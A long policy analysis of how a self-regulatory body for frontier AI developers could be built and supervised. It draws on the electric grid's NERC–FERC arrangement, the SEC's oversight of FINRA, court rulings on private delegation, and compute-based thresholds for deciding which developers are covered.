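Thomas proposed a supervised SRO in April 2026 and developed the design further in July. Google proposed its own plan, FARO. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body modeled on FINRA instead of a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). A plan linked to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a similar structure. So Covino was partly right about the developers, or at least about Google.

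The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. Summarizing The Information's reporting, 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both may be true, since officials could have lost interest once two of the most important companies objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

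OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

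| | Who would run it? | Who would pay? | Which government body would supervise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covino's proposal (2024) | An industry association, with a say for civil society | Not specified | An agency that Congress creates or designates |
| Thomas's supervised SRO (2026) | An SRO with the developers as members | The members | A federal agency, which would also decide which companies are covered |
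| FARO, and the Hassabis and Bessent plans (2026) | A standards body separate from the government | The industry | The federal government |
| SAFA (reported September 2026) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not announced | None |

SAFA would fill some of the gaps in the voluntary pledges. It would write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, support outside testing of models before release, and turn each company's earlier promises into common working standards. If it did this well, auditors hired under the Joint Commitment could check a company against those standards rather than only against its own intentions. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to those resources, but they had not settled how to divide the work.

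The membership was also unsettled. SAFA would decide which models needed evaluation, but 李 reports that the first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They might come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, but it is hard to see how SAFA could compel them. Meta's chief executive had opposed a regulator with government backing, and an association of his competitors would have less authority over him. Some people in the industry also feared that the standards would shut out competitors.

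The working group discussed well-known candidates for its leadership, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Respected leaders could make the standards more credible, but those leaders would depend on the companies' willingness to accept decisions against them.

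Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are unknown. The Western utilities' 1999 contract scheme, by contrast, had a schedule of fines. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such a body would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The three companies do not appear to have announced SAFA's launch or any change to the plan since then.

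Thomas found that the proposals left enforcement questions open, including whether any of these bodies could block a release. Covino doesn't address that question either. A body that can only advise against a release has roughly the power that NERC had in 2003, when it could embarrass a utility but not stop it.

### Bills that would rely on someone else

Three bills in Congress, known as FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR, would use an agency or licensed verifiers instead of an SRO. The government could revoke the license of a verifier that is too lenient, which would partly answer the objection that verifiers will want to please the companies that pay them. Licensing would also let the government begin without first building a large inspectorate.

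Anthropic has also circulated a bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected to a passage that would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the passage was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The draft specifies who could stop a release, but it sets a high standard of proof. A court would need persuasive evidence of imminent catastrophe before the model was in wide use, and the developer would probably hold most of that evidence.

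The prospects for any of these bills looked poor in the fall. Duball reported that Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report. If an AI bill took as long to pass as the grid's did, its technical rules would become obsolete several times over. That is a reason for Congress to decide who has authority and leave the technical rules to a body that can revise them.

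### Why developers want rules, and why they might break them

Developers have asked for restraint more openly than utilities ever did. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In September Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow down and promised, as a first step, to give outside evaluators permanent employee-level access to Anthropic. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the same step.

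A toy example shows why people who run AI companies might ask the government to help them slow down. Suppose two developers each have a new model and must decide whether to hold it back for three months of safety work. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 3. If both release, each gets 1. If only one waits, it gets 0 because its customers leave, and its rival gets 4. Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. A promise to wait won't change that, but a penalty of more than 1 for releasing early will make waiting the better choice. Both developers should welcome the penalty, since it leaves each of them with 3.

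Now suppose that an accident with a hastily released model would discredit the whole industry, and that this danger cuts the payoff for releasing alone from 4 to 2. Each developer now prefers to wait if the other waits (3 against 2), but still prefers to release if the other releases (1 against 0). The developers then mainly need to trust each other to wait. Honest auditors could make that trust possible even without fines, so a body like SAFA might be enough.

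There is evidence for both versions. The Hugging Face breach involved OpenAI's agents, but the accord that followed put new duties on six companies, so one developer's accident does affect the others. Altman's quick agreement with Amodei also suggests that he is willing to wait if his rival does. But agreeing was easy, and commercial pressure has pushed the other way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing and that staff concerns about security went unheeded months before the breach.

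The payoffs probably also change over time. Right after an accident, restraint looks like good business because everyone can see how much harm another one would do. A year later, memories of the accident have faded and a rival is winning customers with a new model. Gent had the same worry about utilities six months after the 2003 blackout. An organization that relies on its members' goodwill would therefore be strongest just after a scandal and would have weakened by the time the next one was developing.

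The developers' interests differ as well. If everyone pauses, a company in the lead loses part of its advantage, while a company that has fallen behind may welcome the time to catch up, unless the rules are so costly that only the leaders can afford them. Nvidia sells chips to most of the others, so a slower race could reduce its sales whoever is ahead. Huang said after the White House meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If that were always true, the safest course would also be the most profitable, and companies would need no one to enforce safety rules.

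Developers' own policies reflect this dependence on one another. In April 2025 OpenAI said in its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is reasonable for one company, which gains little by holding back while a rival releases something equally dangerous. But if every developer reserves the same right, a single company outside the rules can lead all the others to relax their requirements.

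## Legal authority and the supervising agency

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, added in 2005, makes reliability rules compulsory for grid companies. It fills about three pages of the U.S. Code, and much of it concerns FERC's control over NERC.

### FERC's powers under section 215

FERC may certify only one ERO. An applicant must show that it can develop and enforce standards. Its rules must keep it independent of the companies it regulates, while giving them a fair say in choosing its directors, and must provide for fair hearings and public comment. NERC needs FERC's approval to change any of its rules, including these safeguards. FERC can also propose rule changes itself, and it reviews NERC's business plan and budget every year.

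NERC must file every proposed standard with FERC. FERC may approve one that is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give "due weight" to NERC's expertise on technical content, but judge a standard's effect on competition independently. An AI statute would need a similar instruction on competition, because with only a dozen developers, a technically sound rule could easily put one of them at a disadvantage.

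If FERC disapproves any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC. It can also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, and has often done so.

FERC can't write a standard. First and Faugust call this a "thumbs up or thumbs down role", in which NERC drafts the standard and also drafts the revision if FERC sends it back. FERC's regulations let it set NERC a deadline, but the deadline must leave time for the public drafting process that the statute requires. In 2007 FERC avoided choosing between flawed standards and none at all by approving flawed standards, which made them binding, and separately ordering NERC to improve them. One commenter objected that the statute doesn't allow conditional approval. FERC replied that it was taking two independent actions and that the statute authorized both.

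Thomas writes that FERC can't impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately to an order. That seems too strong, since section 215 allows FERC to take any action "necessary or appropriate" against NERC to make it obey. Still, punishing NERC would not produce the missing standard, and FERC has no power to write one itself.

Before NERC penalizes a company, it must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It then files the record with FERC, and the penalty can't take effect until the 31st day after that. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for review, and FERC can also start a review on its own. A review doesn't suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. FERC can also cancel the penalty.

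FERC can also bypass NERC. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, it can order a company to comply and penalize it, even if the company is only "about to engage" in a violation. The "about to engage" clause may be the most useful one for an AI statute to copy. Delaying a fine by a month does little harm, but a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon and can never recall the copies. An AI supervisor would need the power to stop a release in advance and a hearing process fast enough to finish before the release.

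Congress also barred FERC and NERC from ordering companies to build power plants or transmission lines and from setting standards for the adequacy or safety of electric service. States can still regulate safety and reliability as long as their rules don't contradict a reliability standard. If a company or NERC complains of a conflict, FERC has 90 days to decide. Congress let New York set stricter reliability rules for itself as long as they don't make other states' power less reliable. This approach overrides less state law than Anthropic's draft bill, whose broad override drew criticism. Under a similar rule for AI, California's and New York's AI laws could stand until someone showed an actual conflict.

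### What the SEC can do that FERC cannot

Congress gave the SEC more control over the bodies it supervises. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of an SRO such as FINRA. It must first publish the text of the change and its reasons, and let people object, in person if they wish. It can also suspend or revoke an SRO's registration, and remove directors who have no reasonable excuse for failing to enforce the rules.

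The SEC, however, must approve an SRO's proposed rule, reject it or open proceedings within 45 days of publishing it, or 90 if it extends the period. The whole process can take at most 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadlines, the law treats the rule as approved. Section 215 sets no deadline for FERC to decide on a standard, and a standard has no legal force if FERC never acts on it.

The SEC gained some of these powers over time. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the 1934 securities law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to hold power in reserve and hoped never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change the exchanges' rules, review their discipline and enforce the law directly. The essay predicts the same shift toward government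 control for any AI body that combines rule-writing, investigation and punishment.

Thomas would give an AI supervisor both agencies' powers from the start. It could request a rule on a given topic by a deadline, as FERC can, and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. He argues that without this threat, an SRO's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. To keep a politicized supervisor from taking over the drafting, he would limit its edits to subjects listed in the statute and require public comment, stated reasons and judicial review.

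### How much power a private body may hold

The main constitutional limit on a self-regulatory organization is the private nondelegation doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the government may give a private party governmental authority only if the party works under an agency that has "authority and surveillance" over the party's actions.

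Two coal cases set limits on the regulatory power Congress can give private companies. A 1935 law let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with miners and bind smaller producers to the result. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down because it let some businesses regulate their competitors. Congress then created boards of producers that could only propose prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this arrangement in 1940.

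The Court relaxed the test somewhat in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The case concerned a private company that estimates the costs of a telephone subsidy fund for the Federal Communications Commission, which then sets the charges. Challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court said it was enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency that approved every AI rule without reading it might therefore satisfy the Constitution, but its review would not improve safety. Copying the SEC's automatic approvals would still be risky, because a rule could then take effect without any agency decision.

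The hardest current cases concern horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to rewrite the rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

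These courts still disagree about enforcement. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority's power to investigate, fine and sue was unconstitutional because the FTC could act only after a penalty had taken effect. It added that an accused person might settle before the FTC saw the case. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that nobody has to accept a sanction without a chance of review, and that the FTC could write rules requiring the Authority to get permission before bringing a case. The Eighth Circuit sided with the Authority in 2024.

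Parties in both the Fifth and Sixth Circuit cases have asked the Supreme Court to review the rulings, including the federal government, which wants the Fifth Circuit's decision reversed. The petitions were pending on September 8, according to the Congressional Research Service. Meanwhile, the Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold.

FINRA has done better in court, although it lost on its harshest penalty, expulsion. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. unanimously barred it from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). Alpine wanted a broader ruling, but on June 2, 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, which leaves room for later challenges (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). The Trump administration had opposed the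 appeal without defending FINRA's structure. It argued only that a case at such an early stage was a poor one for deciding so large a question (Quinn Emanuel, *FINRA Under Fire*).

In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit. She said that her court had no jurisdiction over Alpine's claim that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury, and that Alpine would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

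| | FERC over NERC | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the horse-racing Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency rewrite the rules itself? | No, but it can reject a standard or order a new one | Yes | Yes, since Congress amended the law |
| Can it enforce the rules itself? | Yes | Yes | No, according to the Fifth Circuit |
| When can a penalty take effect? | On the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC | Sometimes before SEC review, but FINRA changed its rules after the ruling on expulsions | At once, unless a judge or the FTC suspends it |
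| Can it remove the private body's directors? | Section 215 gives no specific power to do so | Yes, for misconduct | No, according to the Fifth Circuit |

The grid's enforcement arrangement looks legally safer than horse racing's because FERC sees every penalty before it takes effect and can bring its own cases. But FERC is the weakest of the three agencies on rule-writing, and Thomas notes that some courts have suggested a supervisor must be able to edit an SRO's rules. NERC has a good defense, because its standards bind no one until FERC approves them, which is what the Supreme Court asked for in 2025. An appeals court also affirmed FERC's certification of NERC in 2009, in *Alcoa v. FERC*. Still, Congress would gain little by denying an AI supervisor the power to edit rules, and would take an avoidable legal risk.

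### The Appointments Clause objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objects to an AI body on different grounds, arguing in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a copy for AI would be too. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets how officers who wield federal power are appointed, usually by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. FINRA's staff examine firms, enforce securities law and write regulations, but none of them were appointed this way. The foundation has made the same argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

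Judge Howell rejected the argument in Alpine's case. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she held FINRA is a private entity, so the president doesn't need to appoint its officers. This is one trial court's decision, and the appeals court had left the question open in 2024. The objection is weaker than Morgan's article suggests, but it could still succeed.

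Protecting an SRO from one of these doctrines can expose it to the other. Close government control answers the charge that Congress gave power away. But with enough control, a court may decide that the SRO is part of the government, and its officers would then have to be appointed as the Constitution requires. The Supreme Court decided in 1995 that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government because Congress had created it by statute for governmental purposes and kept permanent authority for the government to appoint most of its directors. Congress has declared that NERC is not a government agency, but that declaration doesn't bind the courts. It probably helps NERC more that it existed for decades before FERC certified it, and that the government doesn't appoint a majority of its board.

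That suggests certifying an existing private organization for AI and letting it choose its own directors. Thomas's design mostly fits, because the supervisor could veto board candidates but not appoint them. The statute might have to name the first independent directors, but the government would still have a much smaller role than it does at Amtrak, where its control over the board is permanent.

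Thomas considers it an advantage that the president couldn't remove the SRO's board, while Morgan thinks nobody should exercise executive power outside the president's control. Better drafting can't resolve this disagreement. If the courts come to agree with Morgan, an AI SRO could still test models and recommend action, but government officials would have to handle enforcement.

In *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy proposes that a private body test models and investigate failures. A federal agency could rewrite the body's binding rules and would review serious sanctions before they took effect. The regime would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

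The Cato Institute essay goes further and proposes splitting the body by type of risk. A private evaluator of cyber risks would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services, and so on. Federal agencies would decide whether to impose fines or block releases, or at least promptly review the evaluators' decisions to do so. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set minimum requirements for every evaluator's tests.

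Splitting the body into several evaluators reduces the constitutional problem, but developers could then choose the most lenient one. The essay acknowledges this risk and offers the common minimum as a remedy. A general-purpose model may also pose both cyber and biological risks, so one release could need several approvals. Section 215 avoids both problems by allowing only one ERO. For a handful of developers, a single evaluator backed by a public enforcer seems simpler.

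### Which agency should supervise

The agency supervising an AI self-regulator would need to understand the models, handle classified findings and withstand political pressure. The usual way to protect a regulator from politics was to make it an independent agency, whose leaders the president could fire only for cause. But on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the FTC at will. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the decision covers the heads of most independent agencies. That would presumably include FERC's commissioners, so the grid's supervisor is probably less independent now than during NERC's first 19 years of enforcement.

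Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to choose one supervising agency over another, and that the SRO's board has to provide the insulation from the president. This is only partly convincing, because the president couldn't fire the board but could fire the agency officials who approve its budget and can veto its new directors and edit its rules. The requirement that the agency give reasons for its edits and defend them in court would help more than long terms for directors.

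Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that tests of frontier models would soon produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done. A body with early access to every laboratory's models would also become a prime target for spies. They recommend three levels of disclosure from the beginning: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence to help evaluators design tests, but the government would not write the tests.

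The SEC, which the Bessent plan reportedly names as supervisor, has more experience overseeing SROs than any other agency. Thomas objects that it lacks the expertise and the clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Expertise is the easier of the two to acquire. FERC mainly regulated energy markets in 2005, but it set up an Office of Electric Reliability and approved the first standards in about eighteen months. However, FERC already regulated much of the power industry, whereas the SEC would have to take on both an unfamiliar technology and classified work.

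The Commerce Department already has CAISI, which Thomas, citing an OpenAI policy paper, calls the core to build around. Hoefer also suggests Commerce as the supervising agency. CAISI is now part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but doesn't regulate, so Thomas would move CAISI's model testing and coordination with other agencies into a separate supervisor within Commerce. He concedes that the department traditionally promotes industry. The export controls of June 2026 show that it can also treat a developer severely, which makes clear procedures more important. Some people planning SAFA doubted that CAISI had the resources for harder tests.

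The Energy Department oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it is used to secrecy. But Thomas rules it out because it has no regulatory culture and would treat every question as one about energy. A new agency would avoid inherited habits, but it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up.

Commerce, with an enlarged CAISI, looks like the best of these choices for the next few years. It already has people who test the models, and they are the scarcest resource a supervisor needs. Congress could copy the procedures for supervising an SRO from FERC and the SEC. Commerce would be a weaker choice if Congress left CAISI at its present size, because a supervisor that can't check an SRO's technical claims will end up approving whatever the SRO submits.

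### Whether Congress could use an ordinary agency

The supervising agency's need for expertise also complicates the argument for having an SRO. An SRO can pay engineers more than the civil service can, but the agency that approves its rules also needs engineers to evaluate them. An SRO therefore reduces the number of experts the government has to hire, but the government still needs some.

Thomas admits that Congress could also let an agency hire outside the normal pay scale, fund itself through fees on industry, bypass the usual public comment procedure, and include industry experts on its technical committees. But he argues that Congress has repeatedly given this combination of freedoms to SROs and never to a regulator.

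But parts of the package already exist in government. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, runs on fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale. Congress could therefore follow precedent in freeing an AI agency from yearly appropriations. Paying a federal engineer $1 million would be new, though, and Thomas's prediction about Congress seems right on that point.

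An SRO's funding gives it little advantage over an agency that Congress is willing to fund through fees. Thomas proposes charging providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers, much as NERC's charges reach everyone who uses electricity. Congress could levy the same charge to fund a federal agency.

The claim about speed is the weakest of the three. An SRO can draft rules quickly, but binding rules must then wait for the supervisor's approval, and serious penalties may have to wait as well. The Cato Institute essay criticizes the whole model on this ground, arguing that the oversight that keeps an SRO constitutional brings back the delays the SRO was supposed to avoid. In 2006, FERC worried that the formal consensus process it was accepting for grid standards might not produce them in time. An SRO would probably be faster than an agency at revising test methods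 that don't need approval each time. For a binding rule, a well-funded agency exempt from the usual procedures might be just as quick.

An SRO's main remaining advantage over a direct regulator is in hiring, though it also puts some distance between the White House and the people who run the tests. These are good reasons to prefer an SRO, but they depend on what Congress will agree to. If Congress were willing to pay public engineers market salaries, it could create a direct regulator and avoid most of the constitutional litigation.

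### What a body could enforce without a statute

A body that relies on its members' consent largely avoids these constitutional problems because it exercises no government power. Hoefer calls compulsory membership "the constitutional hinge" for that reason. But a consent-based body has little authority over anyone who does not consent, and it faces antitrust risk.

AI developers could agree by contract to pay fines, as the Western utilities had by 1999, and to give access to their models. Nguyen and colleagues report that outside evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. They propose combining several years of funding and access in one agreement, covering models that a company uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. A court could enforce such a contract, but only against a company that had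 signed it and only until it ended.

The government could add pressure as a customer. Thomas suggests that the executive branch buy only from developers that follow standards CAISI has approved. This could matter a lot to a company that wants defense contracts but very little to one that earns its money from advertising. A developer that didn't follow the standards would lose government sales but could still release its model to everyone else.

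The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which limits what AI developers can agree to among themselves. They can usually share test methods or publish standards that each company is free to adopt. Agreeing to delay new models is much riskier, because it deprives customers of products that competition would have given them. Good motives may not protect developers from liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. If members that sell chips or cloud computing jointly refused to supply a developer that would not join, the developer could also sue them for organizing a boycott.

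An assurance from the Department of Justice, like the one the Western utilities sought, wouldn't stop a lawsuit by a competitor or a state. Thomas proposes stronger protection under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers to form an early version of the SRO, and the agreement would be exempt from antitrust liability. This early SRO would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI.

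An agreement of this kind could let developers coordinate on safety tests, and perhaps on delays if its terms covered them. It could not force Meta or any other developer to join, and it would depend on the president's support. Under it, though, the organization could acquire staff, test methods and experience before Congress acted, as NERC had by 2005. Compulsory membership also came late in finance, where, according to Hoefer, Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, 49 years after it first regulated the exchanges.

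## Which companies are bound

Even when a statute makes membership compulsory, someone has to decide which companies it covers. For the grid, Congress made the coverage very broad and let NERC narrow it. Section 215 covers all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, and "users", read literally, could include every factory that buys electricity.

### How NERC narrows the statute

NERC's standards normally cover transmission equipment that runs at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more, but not equipment below that. They cover a generator connected at 100 kV or more if its own capacity exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure close to megawatts) or its whole plant's capacity exceeds 75 MVA. NERC lists the companies that own or operate this equipment on its public register.

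Voltage is easy to check, and a fixed threshold leaves little room for favoritism. Regional bodies used to have discretion over which facilities the standards covered, and the Northeast's regional body used an impact test that excluded many lines above 100 kV. In 2010 FERC told NERC to end that discretion.

But voltage is an imperfect measure of how much equipment matters to the grid. In September 2011 a blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California. A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that operators had overlooked how equipment below 100 kV could affect the wider system. NERC can make exceptions case by case. It can register a company below the thresholds if NERC can show that the company is material to reliability, and it can leave out a company that meets the thresholds but isn't material. A company that disagrees can appeal to NERC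 and then to FERC.

NERC has also had to draw new lines for equipment that the original thresholds missed.

| Equipment | Threshold for registration | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines and substations | 100 kV or more | In force |
| Generators in general | One unit above 20 MVA or a plant above 75 MVA, connected at 100 kV or more | In force |
| Smaller solar, wind and battery plants | 20 MVA or more in total, connected at 60 kV or more | In force; NERC finished registering the owners in May 2026 |
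| Data centers and cryptocurrency mines | 50 megawatts (MW) or more, connected at 100 kV or more | Awaiting FERC's approval |

### Solar, wind and battery plants

The generator thresholds suited a grid of large power stations. Solar and battery plants, and most modern wind farms, connect through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to the grid's alternating current. Many of these plants are small, and their inverters' software can cut output within a fraction of a second when the voltage dips. In August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused faults on transmission lines, and solar plants cut their output by about 1,200 MW.

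Plants with similar equipment and settings tend to react the same way, so a threshold applied to one plant at a time can miss a large risk. Twenty solar plants of 50 MVA each together have the capacity of a large nuclear reactor, and under the old rules none of them had to register. The clause on materiality probably helped little, because no single plant was material.

FERC ordered NERC in November 2022 to find and register the missing owners. FERC approved the new registration criteria on June 27, 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition*. The criteria created a second category of generator owners and operators, which starts at a combined capacity of 20 MVA, as Husch Blackwell's *FERC Approves NERC’s Expanded Registration Requirements* explains. NERC then had to change its glossary, because the standards apply to "generator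 owners" as the glossary defines them, and it asked FERC for that change in August 2025. NERC finished registering the owners almost ten years after the wildfire.

### Data centers

Large data centers pose the opposite problem, a sudden loss of demand. When the voltage dips, a data center may protect its servers by switching to backup power. If many do so at once, the grid has more generation than it needs. Voltage then rises, which can make nearby generators or other customers disconnect too.

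On July 10, 2024, a fault on a transmission line caused data centers to drop about 1,500 MW of demand at once, and most of it stayed off the grid for hours. The law firm Steptoe describes NERC's response. Until then, registration had depended almost entirely on owning or operating generation or transmission. In March 2026, a NERC working group concluded that large customers posed serious risks that registered companies could not adequately address. On April 1, NERC published draft criteria for registering data centers and cryptocurrency mines, its first for a specific kind of electricity customer.

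FERC then made NERC's own timetable compulsory. Its July 16 *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) required the first standards by December 31 because the commissioners wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines." Six days later, a routine fault in northern Virginia set off the largest event of this kind in the history of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, according to Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). Demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) says that PJM brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes, where the standard allows thirty, and reported no significant effect on reliability.

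The April draft would have covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV or higher. After receiving comments, NERC (2026) raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV in a revision published on August 19. The change exempts smaller sites, but it may repeat the mistake made with solar plants, since several 40 MW data centers with the same protective settings could all disconnect together. However, NERC's working group thought a single 500 MW site might be more dangerous than several 100 MW sites, so starting with the largest is defensible.

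The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). So as of early December 2026, the rules do not yet bind any data center. Texas RE estimated in August that FERC would approve them in the first quarter of 2027. It also said NERC has yet to draft a standard on how data centers must behave during disturbances, the problem that the July event exposed.

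These rules will bring some AI companies under NERC, but only as users of electricity. NERC defines the demand it wants to regulate by the equipment that draws the power, such as servers and networking hardware, regardless of what the servers are doing, so cryptocurrency miners may also have to register. A frontier developer that rents all its computing probably won't have to, because the registrations are for a site's owner and operator. A developer that does register would have to keep its data centers connected when the voltage dips, but it could release a dangerous model without breaking any NERC standard.

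### What could define a frontier developer

NERC's thresholds work because voltage and capacity are physical quantities that change slowly. AI has no measure that is both as easy to check and as closely tied to the risk. The main candidates for an AI threshold are training computation, company finances and measured capability. A power to designate individual companies could serve as a backup.

Training computation is the most common criterion for deciding which developers are bound. Thomas proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in July 2026, when he thought only a handful of models on the market exceeded it. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it lets regulators designate other models. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois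 has also enacted a law on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These figures weaken the case for a line at 10^26. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks.

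Anthropic would probably still have to join Thomas's SRO. One model above the threshold is enough, and Kaplan said only that "most" of Anthropic's models fall below it, so the largest may exceed it. But a rule that applied to each model separately would not cover most of the models Anthropic released this year. A developer as efficient as Anthropic that never built a larger model would not be bound at all.

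The disclosure also suggests that the line may not be easy to enforce. McCandlish said people often overestimate the computation behind Anthropic's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An outsider can measure a power line's voltage, but a supervisor would need a developer's internal records to know how much computation it used, and might need them before the developer was on the register.

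Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and fall below even the European threshold in three. A supervisor that kept lowering its threshold to match would cover more and more companies whose models are ordinary. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which passes on some of the larger model's ability without adding the larger model's training computation to the small model's total.

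Company finances are easier to verify, since large companies have audited accounts, and a financial test doesn't penalize or reward efficient training. But a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything, so spending on computing would be a better trigger than revenue. Thomas wants startups that develop new models to belong to the SRO, partly so that they have a vote. He argues that taking part costs little compared with frontier-scale computing.

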